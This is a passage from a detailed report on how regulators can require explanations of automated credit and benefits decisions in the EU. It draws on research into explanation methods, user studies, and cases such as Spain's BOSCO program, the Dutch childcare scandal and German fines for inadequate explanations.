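- LIME, which approximates the model near the applicant with a simple linear formula, might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances.
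- Anchors, which looks for a few facts that almost settle the outcome by themselves, might show that the model refuses nearly everyone with some harmless characteristic.

They proved that even if the applicant's intuition is correct, such a conflict shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere among similar cases. In the €5 example, the applicant is refused and an imaginary person with €5 more is approved. If both should get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. Since most models are wrong somewhere, the conflict gives the lender little reason to reverse the applicant's refusal.

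The proofs do not cover SHAP. According to a footnote, a variant of it is unlikely to do better, because it relies heavily on the model's output for people very unlike the applicant. Meding and König also worked on the Explanation Cards, and the 2022 paper by Bordt and colleagues comes from the University of Tübingen too, so these three critical papers are not fully independent. That matters little for the proofs, which anyone can check, but more for the judgement that the methods are of little use in practice. An applicant does not always need proof of a mistake, because a strange explanation may be enough to make an employee look at the file again.

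#### Evidence that could show a mistake

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence, and the simplest is incorrect data. If the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name, the applicant's true score is 570, and a lender that trusts its own formula has to approve her. To discover the error, she needs a list of the data the lender used about her. Huang and Grote likewise consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find data errors, since the one the lender sends may not mention the incorrect item.

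Both papers also propose letting applicants put a limited number of their own what-if questions to the model, so that applicants, not the lender, choose the counterfactuals. The limit is important because anyone who knows which inputs the invented formula uses could reconstruct it from four scores. If the model answered only yes or no, reconstructing the formula would take more questions, and the lender's trade secret would be somewhat safer.

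Disagreement between equally good models is another kind of evidence. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random starting numbers, so a lender could have got a different model that was just as accurate overall. If it trained 20 such models, and 14 refused the applicant while 6 approved her, at least 6 would be wrong about her case, whichever decision is right. This split would show that the result depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for a person to look at her case. It would not mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because all 14 refusals are right if she should be refused.

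Finally, the applicant may have relevant evidence that the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The paper shows that, for ideal models, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, somebody at the bank has to judge how much the contract matters, because the model has no input for it.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to these kinds of evidence. This is convincing for the list of data, because applicants can request a copy of their personal data. The right to be heard about a fully automated decision also supports letting them submit new evidence. It is much less clear that a lender has to train 20 models or answer what-if questions, and the CJEU has not required either. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals could be costly and expose proprietary information.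 But they argue that the right to contest a decision may be meaningless without such evidence, and that lenders that cannot provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

### Explanation or justification?

Some critics think better descriptions of the model would still not give applicants what they need. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) warns that technical explanations can create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply formally but people learn nothing they can use. One of his examples is an explanation that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. This may describe the model accurately, but she cannot learn from it whether a lender is allowed to count her age against her.

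Górski wants companies to justify their decisions as well. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how somebody reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. If a lender had to justify refusing the applicant with 530 points, it might say that repayments already take 40% of her income, and that too many borrowers in that position default when they take on another loan. She could dispute this by showing that one of her debts ends next month, but she can't do much with the statement that her debt ratio contributed −40.

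A justification may have nothing to do with the real cause of a refusal. A competent employee can find a respectable reason for almost any refusal, including one that resulted from a data error. The CJEU's insistence on the procedure "actually applied" is therefore important. Górski avoids part of this problem by reading the right to an explanation as covering both the technical account and the legal justification. The applicant could then compare the two, although she would still depend on the lender for both.

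Lawyers and computer scientists have not worked out together what a legally adequate explanation is. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives requirements for explanation methods from several areas of law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company managers. A later systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most of the literature meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

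*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the Act's requirements into properties such as faithfulness to the model, robustness and complexity, and ranks explanation methods by their potential to comply. Such a ranking can help a company choose a method, but even the top-ranked method may not be good enough for the applicant. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) warned in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that rules which ignore the technical limits of these methods could become a "box-ticking" exercise.

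### What people do with explanations

Developers of explanation methods seldom run experiments to find out whether explanations help people. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 7% of papers proposing counterfactual methods tested them on users in any way. In earlier experiments, people generally said that counterfactuals were useful, but when researchers measured how well people understood the system, only some found an improvement.

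Röber and colleagues recruited 236 people online to estimate house prices in the Netherlands with the help of an AI model. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group saw no explanations, one saw SHAP scores, and one saw ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single value for each input. The last group saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range, so a house might need 80 to 90 square metres instead of exactly 85.

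In the first round, participants saw the model's price for each of 20 houses and estimated the true price. The interval group came significantly closer than the group without explanations. The SHAP and single-value groups also did slightly better than that group, but those differences could have been due to chance. The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, so the results do not support the authors' conclusion that intervals are clearly superior.

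The second round tested understanding more directly. Participants saw another 20 houses without the model's price and had to guess it. None of the explanations made people significantly better at guessing. If the same is true of credit, an applicant who has read an explanation of her score may still be unable to predict what would happen if she applied again.

In the last round, people could either let the model estimate the price or do it themselves. Those who had seen intervals chose the model significantly more often than those who had seen no explanations, but this effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house. The researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so they could not tell whether the extra trust was warranted. Trusting the model was mostly sensible in this experiment, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But if a bank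 has wrongly refused someone, an explanation that increases her trust in the model could harm her by persuading her not to complain.

Another set of experiments, which did test whether people notice errors, gives that possibility some support. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model, and showed only some of them how it worked. Those who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

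None of these participants had anything at stake comparable to a refused loan, and house prices are easier to judge than creditworthiness. In the first two rounds of the Dutch experiment, people also learned the true price after each estimate, so they could see how far off the model had been. A refused applicant sees only one decision, and nobody finds out whether she would have repaid the loan.

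## What have real disputes over benefits and credit shown?

In Europe's best-known disputes over benefits and credit software, the people affected usually got no useful explanation. Outsiders found most of the faults, using official documents, data on past decisions or, occasionally, the code. But in at least one case, a one-sentence explanation would probably have let the applicant spot the mistake herself.

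These cases cannot show how often such software goes wrong. There are only a few, and most became known because a journalist, a campaigner or a regulator already suspected a problem. If a bank explains a refusal properly and the customer accepts it, nobody reports it. Some of the programs only applied fixed rules, so they are weak evidence about machine learning.

### Spain's electricity discount

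Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. A household applies to its electricity company, which checks the application with BOSCO, a program that the energy ministry provides. BOSCO answers yes, no, or that the check was impossible. It gives a reason only in the last case, according to *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), in which Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) ordered the government to hand over the program's source code. A rejected household doesn't find out which condition it failed. The court accepted that the electricity company didn't need to know the reason, but pointed out that the household had no other way to learn it.

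FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), an article by a free software association, describes a widowed pensioner whom BOSCO rejected even though the rules entitled her to the discount regardless of income. The program had probably applied an income limit to her by mistake. If someone had told her that the limit was the reason, she could have replied that it did not apply to her.

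Civio, a Spanish non-profit that investigates public bodies, exposed the problem. It had built a website with the market regulator where people could check whether they qualified, and the website's results sometimes differed from BOSCO's, according to Techdirt's *Do Citizens Have A Right To See The Algorithms*. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) adds that dozens of rejected applicants called the organisation. Civio asked the government for the program's documentation and code. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council granted Civio the technical specification and the test results, but not the code. These documents were enough to show that BOSCO turned down people who qualified, and Civio reported the errors so the government could correct them.

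It is harder to say how many people lost money. According to FSFE, about 1.5 million people got the discount after everyone had to reapply in 2018, compared with 2.4 million under the old rules and an estimated 4.5 million who qualified. Software errors cannot account for the whole gap, because the application was also complicated enough to put people off.

Civio then spent six years in court trying to get the code. It lost twice, and the courts ordered it to pay €3,500 in costs. The government claimed copyright in the program, which it had developed itself, and argued that disclosure would be dangerous. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), the judges accepted an official report warning that attackers could use the code to mine cryptocurrency on a ministry's computers.

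On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio. Spanish authorities must give reasons for their decisions, including automated ones, and the court held that the reasons for BOSCO's decisions are in the parameters written into its code. A description of how the program is supposed to work cannot show whether the code follows the law. The court gave copyright little weight because the state had written BOSCO for a public task, not to compete in a market. It also observed that disclosing code makes the weaknesses of any program more dangerous, so if that were reason enough to refuse, no authority would ever have to disclose code.

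Other governments and companies will find ways to distinguish their systems from BOSCO. The court stressed that no independent authority supervised such programs, so a government could argue for more secrecy once an authority does supervise them. The copyright argument is stronger if a benefits office buys its software from a private company. The ruling doesn't affect banks, because it rests on the right of access to public information. It also applies only in Spain. FSFE mentions a Dutch case in which a volunteer failed to get the code of an app that shows parliamentary debates.

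The government still had not delivered the code by the end of 2025, according to Civio's report on its work that year. Civio will be able to look for further errors once it has the code, but the judgment does not directly help the households that BOSCO wrongly rejected.

### Software that picks people to investigate

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, used a self-learning model from 2013 to estimate how likely each application was to be incorrect. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores; the model did not decide claims itself. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority revealed that the model took into account whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the regulator considered discriminatory. A year later it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. According to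 Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who reviewed an application could not see why it had scored highly.

Parents knew even less. The tax authority made many of them repay years of benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, over mistakes as small as a missing signature. Some who asked for their files in 2019 received many pages of blacked-out text. A persistent lawyer, reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and several members of parliament eventually exposed what had happened. The government promised each affected parent at least €30,000 and resigned in January 2021.

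It is unclear how much of this harm the model caused. Many of the worst-treated families came under suspicion because investigators were looking into their childminding agency. Officials chose to demand full repayment, and the highest administrative court upheld this practice until October 2019. A parent who had been given a perfect explanation of her risk score would still have faced the same demand.

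The Netherlands had another system, SyRI, which linked government records on work, benefits, taxes, debts and other matters to find people who might be committing fraud. The government kept the risk model secret, and officials did not have to tell people that the system had flagged them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life because it lacked transparency and safeguards. The judges had not seen the risk model either, so they could not check whether it discriminated or whether the intrusion into people's privacy was justified. They did not find that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. The government did not appeal.

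Sweden's social insurance agency used machine learning to choose which parents to investigate when they claimed benefit for staying at home with a sick child. It refused to disclose how the model worked, arguing that cheats could then avoid detection, so a parent under investigation could not find out why the agency had picked her. In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published an analysis of past checks. It found that women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree were more likely to be investigated despite having done nothing wrong. The journalists could do this analysis without the code because their data covered both parents the model had picked and parents the agency had checked at random.

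The Swedish data protection authority opened an inquiry in 2025, and the agency stopped using the model during the inquiry. In November the authority closed the case without deciding whether the model had been lawful, so parents whom the agency had investigated without good reason had no ruling to rely on.

#### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam tried hard to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that selected social assistance applications for closer review. The city chose an interpretable model with 15 inputs, left out sex and nationality, and described the system in a public register. It consulted outside experts and a council that represents benefit claimants, and the council opposed the plan. In tests, an early version wrongly flagged foreign citizens more often than Dutch ones. The developers largely removed the difference by changing how much each training example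 counted.

In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and it was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city abandoned it. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* reported this in 2025, after the city gave them unusually wide access to the model and its results.

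Smart Check was about as transparent as such a system can be. An official could have worked out how each input affected a particular score, but that would not have revealed the bias, which appeared only when the city compared the results for many people. The model was still unfair, but its openness made the failure easy to study.

### Credit card refusals in Berlin and Hamburg

A German bank's software rejected an online credit card application from a customer with a high income and a good credit rating. According to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2023), when the customer asked why, the bank sent only general information about its scoring process. That made the decision practically impossible to challenge. The customer complained to the Berlin data protection authority, which fined the bank €300,000 in May 2023. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists the bank as Deutsche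 Kreditbank.

The Berlin authority treated a generic answer as a breach of the right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision almost two years before the CJEU confirmed the right to an explanation.

Hamburg's authority went further in 2025 and fined a financial company €492,000. According to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the authority's review of its fines that year, the company's software had refused credit cards to several customers despite their good credit standing. When they asked why, the company did not tell them enough. The authority lowered the fine considerably because the company then worked hard to improve its procedures. The company accepted the fine.

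Both authorities took these failures seriously. The Hamburg fine made up nearly two thirds of the total that authority had imposed by the end of September. The Berlin fine was more than half of that year's total of €549,410, which is given in the city's notice *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*.

But the authorities punished the companies for poor explanations, not for wrong refusals. It is unclear from the Hamburg announcement why the software rejected these customers or whether any of them later got a card. The refusals may have come from incorrect data, a badly chosen rule, or a sensible rule that also rejected some people with good credit.

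Unlike many refused applicants, these customers also had good credit, so they had reason to think something had gone wrong. Someone with a few missed payments might well have assumed the refusal was justified and never asked about it.

### Would the 2021 proposal have helped?

All these systems were in use before any of the AI Act's high-risk requirements applied. If the proposal had been law at the time, it would have covered some of them, but it would not have given anyone affected an explanation.

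| System | Covered by the 2021 proposal? | Covered by the adopted Act? | Likely effect of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOSCO | Probably | Probably not, as it applies fixed rules | Testing before use might have caught errors |
| Dutch childcare model | Unclear, as it only selected claims for review | Probably, on the Commission's draft reading | Checks for bias might have raised the issue of nationality |
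| SyRI | Unclear, for the same reason | Uncertain, as the government kept the method secret | Authorities could have demanded the risk model; residents could not |
| Swedish parental benefit model | Unclear, for the same reason | Probably, on the Commission's draft reading | Checks for bias might have revealed the unequal results |
| Smart Check | Unclear, for the same reason | Probably, on the Commission's draft reading | Little, as the city already did most of what it required |
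| Card refusals in Berlin and Hamburg | Probably, as assessments of creditworthiness | Depends on the technique and perhaps the type of card | Little for customers, whom the GDPR already protected |

The 2021 draft would probably have done more than the adopted Act in the case of BOSCO, because the draft's definition of AI was broad enough to include programs that apply legal rules. Although private electricity companies operate BOSCO, the Tribunal Supremo treats BOSCO's answers as automated action by the state. This supports including it under the draft's entry on benefits, which covered only public authorities and those acting for them.

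Under the proposal, the ministry would have had to test BOSCO before using it, and might have noticed that it rejected people who qualified. The ministry would also have had to write technical documentation, much like the specification and test results in which Civio found the errors. But the proposal reserved that documentation for the authorities, so Civio would still have needed Spain's transparency law to see it.

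The proposal required providers to examine their training data for possible bias, and the adopted Act keeps that requirement. That duty might have helped the Swedish parents. But in the Dutch case, the tax authority would have assessed its own model, and officials who saw nothing wrong with using nationality might have approved it.

The safeguard that worked in Amsterdam was to try the model on a small scale and drop it when the results were bad. Careful preparation alone had not been enough, because the bias in the pilot differed from the bias in the tests. The proposal's closest equivalent to this safeguard was the provider's duty to monitor a system after putting it into use, which the adopted Act keeps.

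The credit card customers needed an explanation, which the GDPR already required and the proposed AI Act did not. Article 86 of the adopted Act would add little for them. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) identifies the AI system's role in the decision as the extra detail to be explained, but that role is obvious when software refuses someone by itself.

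### What explanations can find, and what takes outsiders

An explanation is most useful to someone who knows a fact the software got wrong or a rule it misapplied. The Spanish pensioner needed to know only which condition she had supposedly failed, not the code or statistics. If she had been told within a month, the normal GDPR deadline for answering an access request, she could have objected while the discount could still lower that winter's bills.

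Discrimination is much harder to discover from an explanation of one person's score. A Swedish mother might have learned from a good explanation which facts raised her score, but not that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men.

The information outsiders need depends on the kind of software. They can check a program like BOSCO by comparing its code with the regulations line by line, and any difference is an error. During the case, Civio offered to accept only the part of the code that makes the decision. Outsiders can't check the weights of a credit scoring model this way, because no regulation states how many points to deduct for a missed payment.

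In 2023 the campaign group La Quadrature du Net published old versions of the program that France's family benefits fund, CNAF, used to score households for checks. Using the program's weights, the group calculated scores for invented families and found that a low income or unemployment raised them. This was enough to justify a public debate about whether the fund should treat poverty as a warning sign. But the group could not tell from the code how often the fund investigated families who had done nothing wrong. For that it would have needed the results of real checks, which the journalists in Sweden had.

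Outside scrutiny is also slow and depends on who takes an interest. Civio won its case seven years after its first request, with the help of a lawyer on its own board. Few organisations would pursue such a case over a discount on electricity bills, and perhaps none ever will over a medium-sized bank's scoring model.

Individual explanations could make such work easier. Civio became suspicious partly because rejected applicants kept calling, but none could say which condition they had failed. If BOSCO had given each applicant a reason, Civio could have sorted the calls by reason and seen at once whether pensioners kept failing an income test that did not apply to them.

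## How demanding an explanation can regulators reasonably require?

The Spanish pensioner needed one sentence about her own case, while the Swedish parents needed statistics about thousands of other people. Regulators have to decide which kind of explanation to require, and terms like "meaningful" and "sufficiently transparent" do not specify one. In 2023, Nannini and colleagues reviewed policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK and found that many relied on coarse notions of explanation. They thought this might be partly because there was no consensus on what a valid explanation is or how feasible it is for organisations to provide one.

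### Should lenders have to use models that people can follow?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would regulate the model instead of the explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that a simplified explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box. A refused applicant cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong in her case. With an interpretable model, the bank can find the reason in the formula it used.

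Rudin also denied that interpretable models are usually less accurate than black boxes, at least for data that fit in a table with meaningful columns, such as income and missed payments. She gave the example of three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences, which on data from Florida were about as accurate as COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Her team also entered an interpretable model in a 2018 credit-scoring competition organised by the US company FICO, and it was nearly as accurate as the best black boxes.

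Other credit data are less favourable to her view. In 2015 Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data and found that several complex ones predicted default better than logistic regression. In a 2021 working paper, Andrés Alonso and José Manuel Carbó of the Bank of Spain used data from a large Spanish bank to estimate that a model combining many decision trees could lower the capital the bank had to hold by 12.4% to 17%, compared with a simple regression. They found, however, that the more complex methods did not always predict better.

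The bank would keep that saving, but accuracy matters to applicants too. If a model decides one more application in every hundred correctly, a bank with 10,000 applicants makes 100 more correct decisions. Some people would reasonably prefer a better chance of a correct decision to a clearer explanation when the decision is wrong.

These comparisons mostly test black boxes against plain regression, but better interpretable models exist. In 2022 Elena Dumitrescu and colleagues added simple rules from small decision trees to a logistic regression. The resulting model predicted default about as well as a random forest, which combines hundreds of trees, and an analyst could still interpret it. Banks may also have less to lose than the debate suggests, since research cited by Górski found that they tended to choose simpler models that were accurate enough.

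The best-known test in public policy is a contest that Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. They asked 160 teams to predict outcomes for children in about 4,000 American families, including whether the family would be evicted or go without necessities. The teams had thousands of facts about each family, and many used machine learning. The best entries did only slightly better than a regression with four inputs. A benefits office might still gain from a complex model, but before paying for one, it should check that the model beats a simple one on the office's own data.

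Interpretable models do not necessarily help laypeople. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Andrew Bell and colleagues tested how well people understood models in two policy settings, for example by asking them to predict a model's output. People given interpretable models did no better than those given black boxes with explanations. An interpretable model therefore mainly helps the bank's analysts and any outside examiner, who can find a bad rule by reading the model.

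Rudin offered legislators a strict rule and a milder one. The strict rule would forbid a black box for certain important decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Regulators would then have to define "interpretable", which is difficult, since a scorecard with 300 inputs has a simple form but too many inputs for anyone to keep in mind. The milder rule would make a company that introduces a black box report how accurate an interpretable model would have been. This would be much easier to enforce and would show how much accuracy, if any, the company gains from the black box.

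### Reasons that a person can use

The United States has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit has to give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that her score was too low. The official commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

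The commentary also describes two ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to pick its reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just qualified, or furthest below the average applicant. Other methods are acceptable if they give similar results. This partly answers the complaint that lenders can choose whichever explanation suits them, because a regulator who names the comparison group removes one of those choices. Lenders still have others, especially with complex models, where standard methods can disagree even about the same comparison.

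The form of the reasons also matters. Laypeople may be better served by a counterfactual than by technical detail, according to advice from Singapore cited in *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The paper gives the example of a mortgage that the bank would have approved if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. It also quotes an example from the international association of insurance supervisors, in which an insurer tells a customer that her premium depended 40% on her driving history, 30% on her vehicle type and 20% on her location.

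The percentages are less useful, although they look more informative. The customer cannot tell from them whether her driving history raised or lowered the price, or which accidents the insurer has on file. If the insurer wrote "two accidents in 2024" instead of "driving history", she could object that she had only one. A duty to give reasons should therefore require the company to disclose the facts it relied on, as well as their categories.

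Companies object that people will use explanations to cheat. If a lender tells applicants that a savings account helps, some will open one and leave it almost empty. But a sign of reliability that is so easy to fake is a poor basis for lending. The objection is stronger for benefit fraud, where telling a claimant why software flagged her could show cheats what to hide. A benefits office could avoid much of this risk by giving reasons after its check is over, as long as it does not suspend payment in the meantime.

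Specific reasons give away few trade secrets, since a competitor would need many such letters to reconstruct the model.

### Checking the system instead

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale thought that individual explanations place too great a burden on the people who receive them. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives people information they lack the time and expertise to use. They expected more from duties that do not depend on individual complaints, such as impact assessments and certification, and from organisations that can act for many people.

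Bordt and colleagues reach a similar position from the technical side. They argue that any company using a black box has considerable discretion, which neither explanation methods nor regulation can completely remove. A society that will not accept this discretion has to forbid black boxes for the purpose in question. Otherwise, whether a black box is acceptable depends on how well outsiders can examine it. Bordt and colleagues leave the method of examination to future research.

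Examiners can test a model's decisions directly, compare them across groups and see trade secrets, but audits depend on having enough qualified examiners. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the European Commission, found qualified assessment bodies in extremely short supply. They estimated that an outside body would need about 50 hours to check an average system, including only two hours for the information given to users. Certification would cost the provider up to €23,000 per system.

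Providers of credit scoring software assess their own systems, so relying on audits alone would mean relying on market surveillance authorities. As of last summer, member states had not yet set up many of these authorities.

Audits also miss errors in one person's data. Edwards and Veale are right that most people will never ask for an explanation, but the few who do are likely to include those who know something is wrong.

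### Reasons in law

Górski compares a bank that uses a score to a court that hears an expert. A judge may follow the expert's opinion almost every time, but it would not be acceptable for the judge to write only that the expert had decided the matter. No one expects the judge to explain what happened in their brain, either. Górski wants banks to give reasons as judges do, by setting out the facts and the relevant legal and contractual provisions and arguing from them to the result.

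Data protection authorities have described a similar explanation. Under their guidelines, as Górski quotes them, a company should explain which categories of data it used, why they are relevant, how it built the person's profile, why the profile matters to the decision, and how it used the profile. This doesn't require a formula, so it is easier to understand and protects trade secrets fairly well.

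This approach suits public benefits better than credit. Benefits law lists the conditions for a payment, so an official can name the one that a claimant failed, and the claimant can check it against the law. No law sets out who should get a loan, and although the consumer credit directive restricts what a lender may consider, the lender mostly sets its own policy. To justify a refusal legally, the lender would mostly have to show that each factor it used was relevant and permitted. That would still help an applicant who suspects that the bank held her age against her.

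Górski wants these justifications in addition to a technical account, and suggests that language models could write them from the applicant's data, the output of an explanation tool and rules supplied by experts. The justifications would then take little effort to produce, but it would also be even easier to find a respectable reason for a mistaken refusal. A regulator who allowed this should at least make the bank keep the data and the tool's output, so that somebody can check the justification against them.

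### Asking for more where more is at stake

Financial supervisors mostly favour basing the amount and type of explanation they require on how a model is used and who the explanation is for. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would expect more explanation of a model that decides on loans than of one that searches internal documents. They also distinguish between understanding how a model behaves overall, which matters to developers and supervisors, and what drove one output, which matters to a customer. They found that most existing requirements do not distinguish between audiences, and that the guidelines on managing model risk do not explicitly cover what companies owe affected customers.

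One of their proposals resembles Rudin's milder rule. Developers would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by showing how much better it performs across a range of scenarios. They take the idea from a 2023 report in which the European Banking Authority (EBA) asked banks to avoid unnecessary complexity in the models they use to calculate capital. Those models also affect loan applicants, because EU rules expect banks to use the models' ratings when they approve loans.

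Insurance supervisors have taken a similar position. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion in 2025 on insurers' AI systems outside the Act's high-risk category. It says insurers should adapt explanations to their recipients and, when they cannot fully explain a system, compensate with other safeguards such as closer human oversight. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors mentions the alternative of using complex systems only to challenge and refine traditional models. A bank that did this would keep its scorecard for decisions and use the complex system to find applicants for whom the scorecard works badly. It would gain some of the complex system's accuracy and could still explain every refusal.

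#### Waivers for accurate models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues go further by proposing limited waivers. A company could use a model that falls somewhat short of the required explainability if the model is "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the company would have to accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, continuous monitoring, automatic shutdown in extreme situations and readiness to withdraw the model quickly. They argue that strictly banning such models could stop banks from managing risk well and serving customers better. In a footnote, they also acknowledge that Canadian supervisors and a research institute have reported that complex models may not always be more accurate.

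Neither the GDPR nor the consumer credit directive exempts a lender from explaining a loan decision because its model is accurate, and the CJEU expects an explanation even from a company that chose software that is hard to explain. A supervisor could therefore relax only the requirement for the bank's own staff to understand the model. This could work because a program can find a true counterfactual for one applicant without anybody understanding the whole model. But staff who do not understand the model would struggle to notice when its answer makes no sense.

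#### Models that banks buy

Software from outside suppliers makes all this harder. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, about half of the responding financial firms only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed differ on how to treat bought models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers such a model unfit for use if the bank does not fully understand it. The US guidance allows banks to rely more on testing how the output changes with the inputs, and the Japanese guidance allows validation based on the best information available.

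The Emirati rule would give banks a strong reason to demand information from suppliers, but no bank fully understands a model with thousands of interacting parts. The American approach, which uses tests, is more realistic, and the tests also produce much of what a refused applicant needs to know.

The weakness of a sliding scale is that companies help decide where they fall on it. A bank that considers its own model low-risk will require little explanation of it. The AI Act reduces this problem for credit scoring by classifying it as high-risk, regardless of the bank's own assessment.

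### What the information duty costs

Renda and colleagues estimated that the duty to provide information would cost €3,627 for a system that cost €170,000 to develop, or about 2%. That is 36 cents per application if the system handles 10,000 loan applications. The human oversight and accuracy requirements would each cost much more, and all five requirements together would cost €29,277, or 17% of the development cost. The researchers expected these figures to be about 36% lower by 2025, because companies would do some of the work anyway and learn from experience.

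These numbers are rough. Renda and colleagues completed the study before anyone knew the final text, and they left out outside legal advice, which companies facing unclear rules are likely to buy. At a workshop on certification costs, most experts said €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. The figure for the information duty also leaves out the cost of explaining refusals to applicants, which is low if a bank explains them only on request.

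A company's biggest expense may be its quality management system, the set of internal procedures that the law requires of providers. Setting one up from scratch and having an outside body audit it could cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. A small software company therefore has more reason to worry about this system than about the duty to describe its product.

Much larger cost estimates circulated in 2021. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, calculated that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the Commission's study, objected to how people were using its figures. The main costs applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of all AI systems, and the 17% figure applied only to companies that met none of the requirements already. The study estimated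 a worldwide cost of €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in 2025.

### How the options compare

| Requirement | Feasibility | Use to the applicant | Cost | Risk of gaming | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Good for ordinary credit data | Indirect, unless the bank also explains the result | Sometimes a little accuracy | Low | Easy to copy if published in full |
| Specific reasons | Good | High, if they name the facts used | Low if given on request | Moderate, as lenders can choose among true reasons | Little revealed |
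| Audit by authorities | Limited by staff and expertise | None for errors in her own data | High for the authority or provider | Low if examiners test decisions | Examiners must keep them confidential |
| Legal justification | Best where the law sets conditions | High | Staff time | High without a record of what the model did | Little revealed |
| Demand scaled to risk | Good, and already common in finance | Depends on the level chosen | Varies | Companies may understate the risk | Varies |

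Regulators can reasonably require organisations that refuse someone a loan or benefit to give specific reasons that name the facts used. Almost any organisation can do this, whatever model it has, and the reasons help the people most likely to have found a real mistake. Regulators can also reasonably require a company to prove that a complex model is clearly better than an interpretable one before using it for such decisions. Neither requirement shows whether a model treats women or immigrants worse, so authorities still have to test the results for whole groups.

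Regulators could not reasonably require a bank to explain completely how a complex model reached a score. Few applicants could use the explanation, and it would reveal the model to competitors. The bank's statisticians might also be unable to write one.

### The standards that will fill in the details

The AI Act does not choose between these options, so a lot depends on harmonised standards for providers. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on subjects including transparency, human oversight and logging, according to its *General FAQ*. Günther and colleagues explain that providers that follow a standard are presumed to comply only once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. In October 2026 they still described the standards as under development.

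The standards are behind schedule. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to have a small group of experts already active on the committee finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. At least some of the standards relevant here now seem unlikely to meet that target.

- **Logging.** CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of the first part of a series numbered prEN 18229, went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026.
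- **Transparency.** The second part, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, will contain terminology, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.
- **Human oversight.** The German standards institute published the draft of the third part in August, as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and took comments until 7 October.

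The experts have to address such comments before they can publish a final text. The division of subjects also seems to have changed recently. In March 2026, the Serbian standards institute's entry for the third part still covered both transparency and human oversight (ISS, 2026).

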